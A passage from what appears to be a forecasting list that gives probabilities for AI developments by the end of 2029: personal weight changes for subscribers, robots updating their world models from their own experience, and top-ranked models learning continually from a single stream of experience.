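4. **By December 31, 2029, a leading developer offers individual subscribers a general model with personal weight changes that last at least a month: 35 percent.** The changes could be in an adapter. Notes will probably remain cheaper and easier to correct for most individuals.
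5. **By December 31, 2029, a robot that has sold at least 10,000 units updates its world model's weights from its own experience while customers use it: 15 percent.** Updates that the manufacturer trains centrally and sends to every robot don't count. They are the safer choice, because the manufacturer can test them first.
6. **By December 31, 2029, one of the three best general models on a major independent ranking keeps updating its weights from a single stream of experience: 7 percent.** Oak Lab or a competitor would have to make the algorithm work, train a large model from scratch and catch up with companies that are also improving.
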